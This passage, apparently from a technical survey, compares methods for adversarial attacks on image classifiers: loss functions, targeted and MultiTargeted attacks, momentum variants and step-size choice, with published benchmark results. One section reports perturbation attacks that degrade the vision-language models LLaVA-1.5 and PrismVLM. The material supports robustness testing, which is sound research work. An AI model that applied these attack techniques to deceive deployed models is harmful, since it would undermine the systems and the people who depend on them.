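Most of cross-entropy's deficit comes from a few models. A network by Pang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 85.58% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but less than 1% with either of the other losses. This network and the Atzmon model together account for almost 3 of the 4.5 points that separate cross-entropy from the margin loss in the bottom row. On ordinary models the difference is small. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found that the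 two losses usually performed equally well, with the margin loss slightly better in some cases.

The averages also don't show how much the gap between the margin loss and DLR varies by model. When Croce and Hein took the best result for each loss on each model, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so they consider DLR more stable. The gap was largest on a model by Wang and Zhang, where the best attack with the margin loss left 56.7% robust accuracy and the best with DLR left 35.2%. Both attacks used a very large step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that models like this have a loss surface unsuited to gradient methods, so that PGD with large steps works more like a random search.

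On the 15 most robust of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, however, Auto-PGD did better with the margin loss than with DLR, by at most about one point. The margin loss was also several points better on the Atzmon model. DLR is therefore useful mainly for avoiding some bad failures, rather than as a generally stronger loss. For L2 attacks, the losses performed almost equally well.

Cross-entropy does have an advantage against randomised defences, whose output for the same input varies between runs. A perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary may work on one run and fail on another, so the attacker needs a confident error, and raising cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the true class. In all nine tests that Croce and Hein ran on such defences, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy further with cross-entropy than with DLR.

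### Rescaling the logits to reduce numerical error

In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) call floating-point error a fundamental reason why gradient attacks overestimate robustness. They note that underflow cannot be the whole explanation, because in many cases the gap between the top two logits is below the threshold for underflow. They attribute the remaining error to rounding.

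Rounding could misdirect an attack when the gap is 17, for example. The runner-up's probability is then about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic can store. But softmax software usually scales the exponentials so that the largest is 1, which makes p_y equal to 1 divided by their sum, about 1 + 4 × 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic this sum rounds to 1, so the stored p_y is exactly 1, and the term (p_y − 1)∇z_y disappears while p_r∇z_r remains. The attack then follows only the gradient of the runner-up's logit, and the true class's logit may rise just as fast.

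Yu and Xu's remedy, called MIFPE (for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy:

MIFPE = CE(Tz/Δ, y), where Δ = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ and T = 1.

Both (20, 10, 0) and (400, 200, 0) become (2, 1, 0), with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so nothing underflows. The software has to treat Δ as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise, with two classes, the rescaled gap would always be 1, so the loss would be constant and its gradient zero while the prediction was right.

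Yu and Xu chose T = 1 empirically, while Yu and colleagues derived a value, T*, that the attack recomputes at every step, and named the result T-MIFPE. They assume that rounding can add an absolute error of up to 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic. The relative error is then smallest when the coefficient of the useful part of the gradient is largest. That coefficient depends on whether the attack is targeted and whether it has already succeeded. In the table, c = T/Δ, t is the target class and λ is the underflow threshold (103.28 for 32-bit arithmetic). The probabilities are computed from the rescaled logits.

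| Goal and phase | Coefficient | T* |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, not yet successful | c(1 − p₍₁₎) | the solution of T = ΔB(B − 1)/(−S) |
| Untargeted, successful | c p₍₁₎ | max{1, λΔ/(z₍₁₎ − z_y)} |
| Targeted, not yet successful | c(p₍₁₎ − p_t) | max{1, λΔ/(z₍₁₎ − z_t)} |
| Targeted, successful | c(1 − p₍₁₎) | the solution of T = ΔB(B − 1)/(−S) |

Here B = Σⱼ exp(c(zⱼ − z₍₁₎)) and S = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z₍₁₎)exp(c(zⱼ − z₍₁₎)). Both depend on T through c, so the equation gives T* only implicitly. In the two middle rows the coefficient keeps growing with T, so the rule sets T as high as possible before the probability of the true or target class underflows.

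For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, T* is close to 1. With two classes the equation reduces to T = 1 + exp(−T), which gives T* ≈ 1.28, and T = 1 already gives 97% of the largest possible coefficient. For the logits (20, 10, 0), T* is about 1.14 and T = 1 gives 99%. Only the phase before the attack succeeds should affect an untargeted measurement of robust accuracy, since an image counts as an error from then on. T-MIFPE should therefore improve very little on MIFPE in this measurement.

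Experiments by Yu and colleagues support this. They ran PGD for 100 steps with momentum and a decaying step size, changing only the loss. The table shows robust accuracy for six of their models, alongside RobustBench's figures for AutoAttack, which needs much more computation. The first five models are for CIFAR-10, and the last is for ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

| Model | CE | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
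|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Neural level sets (Atzmon) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
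| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

Rescaling made cross-entropy effective on the Atzmon model and brought PGD within half a point of AutoAttack on most CIFAR-10 models. T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on any model, and did slightly worse on both ImageNet models tested. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences this small may be noise. Their claim that T-MIFPE outperforms existing losses also has exceptions. The plain margin loss was marginally better on the Atzmon model, and a rival attack, GAMA-PGD, was better on both ImageNet models and on two of the three CIFAR-100 models. On the MMA model, robust accuracy stayed more than 7 points above AutoAttack's figure with every loss, so something other than the loss must have limited PGD.

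It is less clear that the gains on ordinary models come from better arithmetic. The theory assumes an absolute error of 2⁻²³, which is reasonable for p_y − 1, a difference between two numbers near 1. But it overstates the error in small probabilities that the software computes directly, because these keep their relative precision until they underflow. MIFPE also changes how much weight each wrong class gets. For logits (2.0, 1.9, 1.8), where floating-point error is negligible, plain cross-entropy weights the runner-up 1.1 times as heavily as the third class. MIFPE turns these logits into (20, 19, 18) and weights the runner-up 2.7 times as heavily. This extra weight on the runner-up might explain much of the improvement. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations, but Yu and colleagues' comparison does not include it.

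### Aiming at a chosen class

A targeted attack descends the loss of the target class t instead of climbing the loss of the true class. Under L-infinity the update is

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ − α sign(∇CE(xₖ, t))),

where Proj is the projection onto the allowed set. The direction it follows is

−∇CE(x, t) = Σ_{i≠t} pᵢ(∇z_t − ∇zᵢ),

which raises the target's logit relative to every other class, and most of all relative to the classes the model currently favours.

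This changes what happens when the logits are large. For logits (400, 200, 0) with the second class as the target, the true class has a stored probability of 1, so the direction is ∇z_t − ∇z_y at full weight. The underflow that stops an untargeted attack does no harm here, provided that the software computes the logarithm of the softmax directly rather than taking the logarithm of a stored zero. The gradient can vanish only after the target has a large lead, when the attack has already succeeded. T-MIFPE's rule for a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded is consistent with this, because it makes T so large that the loss behaves almost like the logit difference z_t − z₍₁₎. However, Yu and colleagues did not test targeted attacks.

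Reaching a single fixed target class is harder than succeeding in the untargeted case, because the perturbed image must land in that class's region rather than anywhere outside the true class's region. How much harder depends on the target. The runner-up on the clean image is often the easiest class to reach, so it suits an evaluator looking for any error. The least likely class is usually the hardest and produces the most striking mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack towards the least likely class still succeeded almost every time on the undefended ImageNet network described earlier, but that class may be unreachable on a robust model.

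A random target tests the typical case, and it can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model predicts only one of the 999 wrong classes anywhere in the ε-ball around an ImageNet photograph. A perfect attack on one random target would then find the error about 0.1% of the time. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found their ResNet-152 with added "denoise" blocks more robust to random-target attacks than their standard ResNet-152. When Gowal and colleagues attacked the same two models with many targets per image and counted any error as a successful attack, the two were about equally robust.

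DLR needs a different denominator for targeted attacks. With the original one, if the target is in third place and the true class in first, the loss is −(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), which is always −1 and has no gradient. Croce and Hein use

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

which requires at least four classes. For logits (20, 10, 0, −10), again with the true class first, the denominator is 25 and the loss is −0.4, −0.8 or −1.2 for the second, third or fourth class as the target. Like the untargeted version, it is unaffected by shifts and rescaling.

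### Finding untargeted errors with one run per class

Although each targeted attack is harder, a set of them can find errors that an untargeted attack misses. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack therefore uses PGD to maximise z_t − z_y for a different wrong class t in each restart. Any misclassification along the way counts as a success, even if the model predicts a class other than t. When there are many classes, the attack can skip all but the T wrong classes with the highest logits.

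Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a one-dimensional linear classifier. A numerical version has an input that can move by δ between −1 and 1, a true class 0, and two wrong classes with

z₁ − z₀ = δ − 1.5 and z₂ − z₀ = −2δ − 1.5.

The model never predicts class 1, because that class's difference is still −0.5 at δ = 1. It predicts class 2 at δ = −1, where the difference is +0.5. The margin loss uses the larger difference, so from any start with δ > 0, PGD moves towards class 1 and gets stuck at δ = 1. It succeeds from half of the starting points, and two random restarts give it a 75% chance of finding the error. Cross-entropy gives extra weight to class 2's steeper slope but still fails from about 38% of starting points. An attack aimed at class 2 moves left from every starting point and always succeeds.

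The same thing happens in random linear classifiers. Gowal and colleagues drew the weights and biases of a million three-class models uniformly from −1 to 1. Where an error existed, PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time, while MultiTargeted, with one run per wrong class, always found it. PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. In models with more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. An untargeted attack is thus least reliable where a good classifier leaves only one or two wrong classes reachable.

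Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted, which makes one run for each of the C − 1 wrong classes, finds the worst case for any model that is linear throughout a convex allowed set, such as an ε-ball. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear, so gradient ascent reaches its highest value from any starting point, and the worst case must be among the results. The margin loss is the maximum of these linear functions and can have several separate peaks. The proof does not extend to non-linear networks, and they constructed examples with non-convex allowed sets where ordinary PGD is more likely to find the worst case. They expected MultiTargeted to do well on adversarially trained models because earlier work had found these to be nearly linear around the training images.

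The test compared ordinary PGD with MultiTargeted on published adversarially trained models, using the same number of gradient evaluations for each attack. Ordinary PGD used settings tuned by grid search for each model, while MultiTargeted used one fixed configuration. Each run had 1,000 steps, and the table shows robust accuracy.

| Model | PGD | MultiTargeted | Best of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
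| Mądry, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

The last column counts an image as an error if PGD, MultiTargeted or a mixture of the two succeeded. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted found nearly all of these errors, and even a single restart per class was more effective than hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD. Adding restarts to PGD hardly helped, which suggests that some images have very few starting points from which it succeeds. Targeting just the two highest-scoring wrong classes clearly beat PGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 models and, at ε = 16/255, on all three ImageNet models.

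PGD did better than MultiTargeted on the Mądry MNIST model. Gowal and colleagues measured how the gradients of the logits varied around the test images and found that the model was far from linear there. With many local peaks for every target, extra restarts matter more than covering every class. On a smaller MNIST model that was closer to linear, MultiTargeted worked better with the same amount of computation.

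Croce and Hein found the same split between datasets when using DLR. On 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy more with targeted DLR, run once for each of nine target classes, than with five restarts of untargeted DLR. The extra runs may explain part of this, but probably not the largest gap, where robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted version was stronger on six of the nine models, despite fewer runs.

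## What does momentum add to the attack?

PGD uses each gradient for one step and then discards it. An attack with momentum keeps a running total of its gradients and steps in the direction of that total. Researchers claim that this makes the perturbations transfer better to other models and helps the attack find more errors on the model it targets. The evidence for better transfer is strong, but the white-box benefit is usually small, at least on robust models.

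### The update

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added momentum to the basic iterative method, which they call I-FGSM. Their attack, MI-FGSM, starts at x₀ = x with an accumulated gradient g₀ = 0. Each of its T steps has three parts:

1. Compute ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) and divide it by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries.
2. Multiply the accumulated gradient by a decay factor μ and add the normalised gradient to it.
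3. Move each pixel value by α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the accumulated gradient.

In symbols,

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α sign(gₖ₊₁), with α = ε/T.

T steps of size ε/T cannot leave the ε-ball, so the attack only has to clip to the pixel range. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM. With μ = 1, all past gradients count equally, and with μ = 0.5, the gradient from three steps ago counts an eighth as much as the current one.

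I-FGSM does not need to normalise the gradient because it uses only the gradient's sign. Momentum keeps a running total in which large gradients outweigh small ones, and Dong and colleagues observed that gradient size varies between iterations. Cross-entropy gradients are tiny while the model is confident and grow as the attack gets closer to causing an error, so without normalisation the later gradients could dominate the total.

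For an L2 bound, the step becomes αgₖ₊₁/‖gₖ₊₁‖₂. A targeted attack accumulates the normalised gradient of L(x, t), the loss for the target class t, and subtracts the step. (The paper's printed formula for the targeted case leaves out the gradient symbol in the numerator. Taken literally, it would add a single number to a vector, so this is clearly a misprint.)

Suppose that the gradients at three successive steps are (1, 5), (1, −5) and (1, 5). The second entry is larger but keeps changing sign, as it would if the attack were stepping back and forth across a narrow ridge. The L1 norm is 6 each time. With μ = 1, the steps are:

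| Step | Normalised gradient | Accumulated gradient | Sign step without momentum | Sign step with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.17, 0.83) | (0.17, 0.83) | (α, α) | (α, α) |
| 2 | (0.17, −0.83) | (0.33, 0) | (α, −α) | (α, 0) |
| 3 | (0.17, 0.83) | (0.50, 0.83) | (α, α) | (α, α) |
| Total | | | (3α, α) | (3α, 2α) |

Momentum cancels the reversal at step 2. The effect is clearer in the L2 version, where the three steps add up to (0.59α, 0.98α) without momentum and (1.71α, 1.84α) with it. With momentum, the attack moves almost three times as far in the first entry, where the gradients agree.

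The sign version is more sensitive to μ. With μ = 0.9, the second entry of the accumulated gradient at step 2 is −0.08. Its sign is still negative, so the attack takes the same three steps as it would without momentum.

### Better transfer

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They used ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, ten steps and μ = 1. The table shows how often perturbations made on Inception v3 caused errors on that network and on three others. The last network had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data.

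| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

I-FGSM is much stronger than FGSM on the attacked network but transfers less well, and its transfer gets worse with more steps. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting because the attack settles on an error specific to one network. MI-FGSM's transfer stayed high as they increased the number of steps to ten. When they varied μ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1, transfer peaked at around μ = 1.

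To explain the improvement, they measured the cosine similarity between successive updates and found it was higher with momentum. They argue that a steadier direction carries the attack past small regions where only one network errs. The measurement is weak evidence for this, because momentum updates follow a running total of gradients, and successive totals share all but one of their terms. Even if the gradients were equally large and all at right angles to each other, the totals after five and six gradients would have a cosine similarity of 0.91.

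Dong and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that steadier updates produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. With a step size of α = ε/T, a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it the same way, so each reversal leaves part of the budget unused. Results in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation. The paper measures how much the attacks changed the images using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of features that a network extracts from two sets of images. At the same budget of 8/255, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. Some of the gain in transfer may therefore come from using more of the budget rather than from finding a better direction.

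Attacking several networks at once improves transfer further. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits and maximised the cross-entropy of the result. When they attacked three networks and tested on a fourth, this transferred better than averaging the probabilities or the losses in every case. Momentum still made a large difference:

| Network held out of the attack | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
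| Inception v3 | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 43.5% | 69.6% |

In a further experiment, the attack ran for 20 steps against six networks at a time, and the resulting adversarial examples were tested on a held-out network that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. Across the three networks tested this way, the success rate was between 10% and 19% without momentum and between 23% and 40% with it. In the L2 version of the experiment, momentum raised the success rate on one of these networks from 36.4% to 66.5%.

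Targeted perturbations transferred far less well, even at ε = 48. With momentum, they produced the target class on the six attacked networks more than 99% of the time. On ordinary held-out networks, the rate was 11% to 18% with momentum and 3% to 9% without it. On adversarially trained ones, it was below 1% with or without momentum.

MI-FGSM won the untargeted and targeted attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Competition. The organisers supplied 5,000 images and ran each attack's output through every submitted defence, with budgets between 4 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The untargeted entry attacked eight networks at once, with ten steps and μ = 1. The contest rewarded transfer because a single perturbed image had to work against all the defences, so the wins are weak evidence of white-box strength.

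### A small white-box effect on robust models

Dong and colleagues also claim that momentum improves white-box success. Their results on single networks are not evidence for this, because I-FGSM already succeeded on 98.6% to 100% of images, leaving almost no room for improvement. MI-FGSM succeeded on 98.5% to 100%.

Momentum has more room to improve attacks on several networks at once. When Dong and colleagues averaged the losses of three networks, momentum raised white-box success by up to 3.2 percentage points, from 93.8% to 97.0%. Tao and colleagues attacked three networks with half the perturbation budget that Dong and colleagues used, and momentum raised success on one of them, Inception-ResNet v2, from 80.1% to 93.1%. But both experiments allowed only ten steps, and Tao and colleagues set each step to a tenth of the budget. Under those conditions, an attack that often reverses direction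 can run out of steps before it causes an error, and an evaluator could simply allow more steps.

Croce and Hein provide a better test in the appendix to their comparison of losses. They ran PGD with and without momentum on the comparison's 43 robust models, using the same step sizes, 100 iterations and five restarts. Their version of momentum, which Auto-PGD also uses, combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement. The table gives robust accuracy under cross-entropy for five of the models.

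| Model | Step ε/4, plain | Step ε/4, momentum | Step 2ε, plain | Step 2ε, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 44.81% | 46.46% | 44.99% |
| Shafahi, CIFAR-10 | 45.60% | 44.50% | 48.83% | 47.07% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.10% | 69.06% | 61.03% | 67.71% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.88% | 90.29% | 91.97% | 91.03% |
| Wong, MNIST | 87.40% | 86.30% | 90.19% | 87.23% |

At a step size of ε/4, adding momentum lowered robust accuracy by about 0.2 points on average over all 43 models, whereas replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered it by more than 4. On 22 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, momentum changed robust accuracy by at most 0.15 points, and on the other three it strengthened the attack by at most 1.1 points. The gains on MNIST were larger, up to 1.2 points. With the margin loss or DLR, momentum gained at most 2 points on any model at this step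 size. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the difference was at most 0.02 points.

Momentum matters more when the step size is poorly chosen. With a step size of 2ε, it improved the attack on 18 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models, often by more than a point. A sign step of 2ε moves every pixel to one end of its allowed interval, so plain PGD can only jump between corners of the ball. Averaging in the previous movement lets pixels take values in between, which probably explains the improvement.

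On the remaining seven models, momentum made the attack worse, by up to 6.7 points on the Wang and Zhang model in the table. Croce and Hein suspect that large steps work like a random search on several of these models. Momentum would make such a search less effective because it shortens the jumps.

These results don't rule out a larger effect from stronger momentum. In Croce and Hein's version, a step's influence falls to a sixteenth after two more steps, while in MI-FGSM with μ = 1 it stays constant. Still, adding momentum to PGD should help little when the attack runs for 100 steps at a sensible step size. This fits AttackBench's finding that the top-ranked attacks use momentum only occasionally.

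### Looking ahead and averaging nearby gradients

Most successors to MI-FGSM try to improve transfer by changing where the attack computes its gradient. Nesterov's method, a standard variant of momentum, first moves the input in the direction of the accumulated gradient and computes the new gradient there. If momentum is about to carry the attack over a peak, the gradient on the far side already points back and can correct the step. The attack based on this idea, NI-FGSM, replaces xₖ with

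x̃ₖ = xₖ + αμgₖ

when it computes the gradient, and otherwise works like MI-FGSM.

Taken literally, this formula produces almost no look-ahead. Each normalised gradient has absolute entries that add up to 1, and the networks in these experiments take 299 × 299 images with 268,203 values. Even after ten steps with μ = 1, the average absolute entry of gₖ is below 0.00004, so the look-ahead is a tiny fraction of an ordinary step. Dividing by the average absolute entry instead of the sum avoids the problem, and makes no difference to MI-FGSM, whose steps depend only on signs.

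In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) doubted that the accumulated gradient was the best direction for looking ahead, because it contains so much old information. Their PI-FGSM looks ahead using only the gradient from the previous step. Their main method, EMI-FGSM, averages the gradients at 11 points spaced along a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous step's average gradient. It then normalises the new average and adds it to the accumulated gradient.

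They compared the attacks on ImageNet using Dong and colleagues' settings. The table shows how well the attacks transferred from Inception v3 to other models. Every attack listed succeeded 100% of the time on Inception v3 itself.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception v4 | Inception v3, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 20.3% | 4.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 44.5% | 13.4% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 51.9% | 13.4% |
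| PI-FGSM | 1 | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 72.7% | 20.3% |

The gain from MI-FGSM is close to what Dong and colleagues found. Looking ahead helped on the ordinary network but made little or no difference on the adversarially trained one. EMI-FGSM did best on both but needed 11 times as many gradients. Transfer rose rapidly as Wang and colleagues increased the number of points to 11 and only slightly after that. The direction of the points also matters, since using random points around the image made the attack transfer less well to ordinary networks, though slightly better to adversarially trained ones.

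The size of these gains depends on the set-up. When Tao and colleagues made perturbations on ResNet-34 with half the budget and tested them on Inception v3, NI-FGSM improved on MI-FGSM by only 1.3 points (38.1% compared with 36.8%), while EMI-FGSM improved on it by 10.6 points.

Looking ahead also raised white-box success in one test where plain momentum did not. When Wang and colleagues attacked four ordinary networks at once, success on Inception-ResNet v2 was 95.6% with I-FGSM, 95.0% with MI-FGSM, 99.2% with NI-FGSM and 99.8% with EMI-FGSM. This was another ten-step attack on undefended networks, so it does not show that looking ahead would find more errors on a robust model under a longer attack.

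### Scaling each pixel separately

Adam, an optimiser widely used to train networks, combines momentum with a separate scale for each entry. It keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. In the three-step example above, with simple averages, the first entry gets 1/1 = 1 and the second gets 1.67/5 = 0.33. The entry whose gradients keep reversing therefore moves a third as far as the one whose gradients agree. The sign function would move both equally far, since it turns every non-zero entry into +1 or −1. According to Tao and colleagues, other researchers have used variants of Adam, and of a related optimiser called AdaBelief, mainly to improve transfer and to make perturbations harder to notice.

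Tao and colleagues point out that PGD's sign step is itself an extreme case of this scaling. If the average of squares covers only the current gradient, each entry is divided by its own absolute value, which leaves its sign. Averaging over all past gradients instead gives AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam. Their own attack, AdaMI, applies the same idea to MI-FGSM. It accumulates gradients in the same way, but replaces the sign step with

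vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ + (1 − β)gₖ₊₁²

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + αₖgₖ₊₁ / √(vₖ₊₁ + δ)),

where the operations apply to each entry separately. The parameter β sets how long the average lasts, and δ here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation. The step size αₖ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the step number. Adam averages the squares of the raw gradients, whereas AdaMI averages the squares of the accumulated ones. With β = 0, AdaMI steps in the same direction as MI-FGSM.

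The theoretical argument for AdaMI is that sign steps need not converge, even when the loss has a single peak. Tao and colleagues cite counterexamples from optimisation theory. A simple case has two pixel changes, a and b, and the loss

−|a − b| − ½|a + b|,

which is highest at a = b = 0. While a + b is positive, the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5) where a exceeds b and (0.5, −1.5) where b exceeds a. In both cases a sign step lowers one value by exactly as much as it raises the other, so a + b never changes. An attack that starts from (0.3, 0.1) ends up stepping back and forth around (0.2, 0.2), however small its steps, unless it happens to land exactly on the line a = b.

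Momentum frees the attack from this trap. The normalised gradients from the two sides, (−0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.75), add up to (−0.5, −0.5), so the accumulated gradient eventually lowers both values. But with μ = 1 and a fixed step size, MI-FGSM then overshoots the peak.

Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave, the step size shrinks as described and μ decays towards zero. A network's loss is not generally concave in its input. They argue that the ε-ball is small enough to treat the loss as concave there, but restarts of PGD would then add little, and Mądry and colleagues found that restarts exposed additional errors on MNIST. The proof also concerns the average of all the points visited, while the attack returns the last one. In the experiments, μ shrinks by less than 1% over ten steps, so they don't test the long-run behaviour that the theorem describes.

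AdaMI transfers modestly better than MI-FGSM. With perturbations made on ResNet-34, AdaMI succeeded 38.4% of the time on Inception v3 and 49.2% on MobileNet v2, compared with 36.8% and 45.8% for MI-FGSM. White-box success was 100% for both. AdaMI's Fréchet Inception distance was also higher, at 34.6 compared with 30.3, so its perturbations changed the images somewhat more. When Tao and colleagues added the same scaling to six other transfer attacks, including NI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, success on Inception v3 rose by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

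AdaMI's white-box gains were larger on two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM. The table gives their accuracy on questions about text in photographs, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. In the rows marked "with OCR", the prompt also included text that software had extracted from the image.

| Model and prompt | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | AdaMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
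| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.3% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with OCR | 58.5% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 33.4% |
| PrismVLM | 56.9% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 21.5% |
| PrismVLM, with OCR | 61.9% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 24.5% |

Momentum alone changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, in line with its small effect on robust classifiers. The adaptive scaling lowered accuracy by a further 2.4 to 7.1 points. Tao and colleagues chose β by grid search but kept standard settings for the other attacks, so some of this advantage may come from tuning.

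### Choosing the momentum coefficient at each step

The conjugate-gradient attack of Yamamura and colleagues (2022), from *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, replaces the fixed μ with a coefficient that it recomputes at every step. Let gₖ now be the current gradient, without normalisation, sₖ₋₁ the previous search direction and yₖ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ the change in the gradient. The new direction is

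sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁, with βₖ = −(gₖ · yₖ) / (sₖ₋₁ · yₖ),

and the attack takes a sign step along sₖ.

This coefficient makes sₖ perpendicular to yₖ, so the attack avoids the direction in which the gradient has just changed. If the first gradient is (1, 5) and the second is (1, −3), then yₖ = (0, 8) and βₖ = 24/40 = 0.6. The new direction is (1, −3) + 0.6 × (1, 5) = (1.6, 0), so the entry that changed sign becomes 0. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 would get (0.42, 0.08) from the same gradients and keep increasing the second pixel, although its latest gradient is negative.

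Yamamura and colleagues designed their conjugate-gradient attack to be strong in the white-box setting and compared it with Auto-PGD on robust models. On most of them, it found more adversarial examples in fewer iterations. This is a harder test than beating I-FGSM, because Auto-PGD already uses momentum and adjusts its step size automatically. They attribute the gain to the conjugate-gradient steps, which take the search to more widely separated parts of the ball.

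## How should the step size be set?

At each step of PGD, the gradient gives a direction and the evaluator has to decide how far to move. Most evaluators use one step size for the whole attack, and their choice can greatly change the result. In tests by Croce and Hein, plain PGD left one CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 17.0% when the step was ε/10 and 4.4% when it was 2ε. On another model the smaller step gave the stronger attack, leaving 1.9% compared with 9.7%.

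A one-pixel example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the budget is ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the loss rises until the pixel has changed by +5, then falls. PGD starts from the clean image and takes 20 steps.

| Step size | Successive changes to the pixel | Closest distance to the peak | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, ..., 2.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 (ε/4) | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6, ... | 1 | 1 |
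| 16 (2ε) | 8, −8, 8, −8, ... | 3 | 13 |

With the smallest step, the attack runs out of iterations before the pixel gets near the peak. The largest step moves the pixel back and forth between the ends of its range and leaves it further from the peak than it was in the clean image. Returning the best point visited instead of the last one limits the damage but does not stop the oscillation. The pixel never settles with the middle step either, although halving that step to 1 at the end would take the pixel straight to the peak.

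### Steps too small to reach the boundary

T steps of size α can change a pixel by at most Tα, so an attack that starts from the clean image needs a step size of at least ε/T to reach the boundary of an L-infinity ball of radius ε. After a random start, a pixel may have to cross the whole interval, which requires at least 2ε/T. These minimum step sizes are sufficient only if the pixel never reverses direction.

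*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that attacks with some standard step sizes never reached the boundary, so their effective budget was well below the stated ε. The paper sets the step size by treating the attack as a random walk. After T random steps, a walk typically ends about √T step lengths from its start, which suggests a step size of ε/√T for L2. For L-infinity, the rule divides this by a factor that grows very slowly with the number of pixels and is about 4.4 for ImageNet images. With 100 steps, the step size is ε/10 for L2 and roughly ε/44 for L-infinity. The L-infinity rule is a weak safeguard against underusing the budget, though, because the norm of δ reaches ε as soon as one pixel changes by ε, and a strong attack usually needs many pixels at that limit.

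*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, contains an example of this mistake. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked a small neural network trained on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network-traffic records for intrusion detection. Each record has 43 numeric features, which they rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They tested ten L-infinity budgets between 0 and 0.30 and averaged the accuracy over this range to get a "robustness index". PGD took ten steps of 0.01. The index was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM, so the iterated attack was weaker than the one-step attack it is built from.

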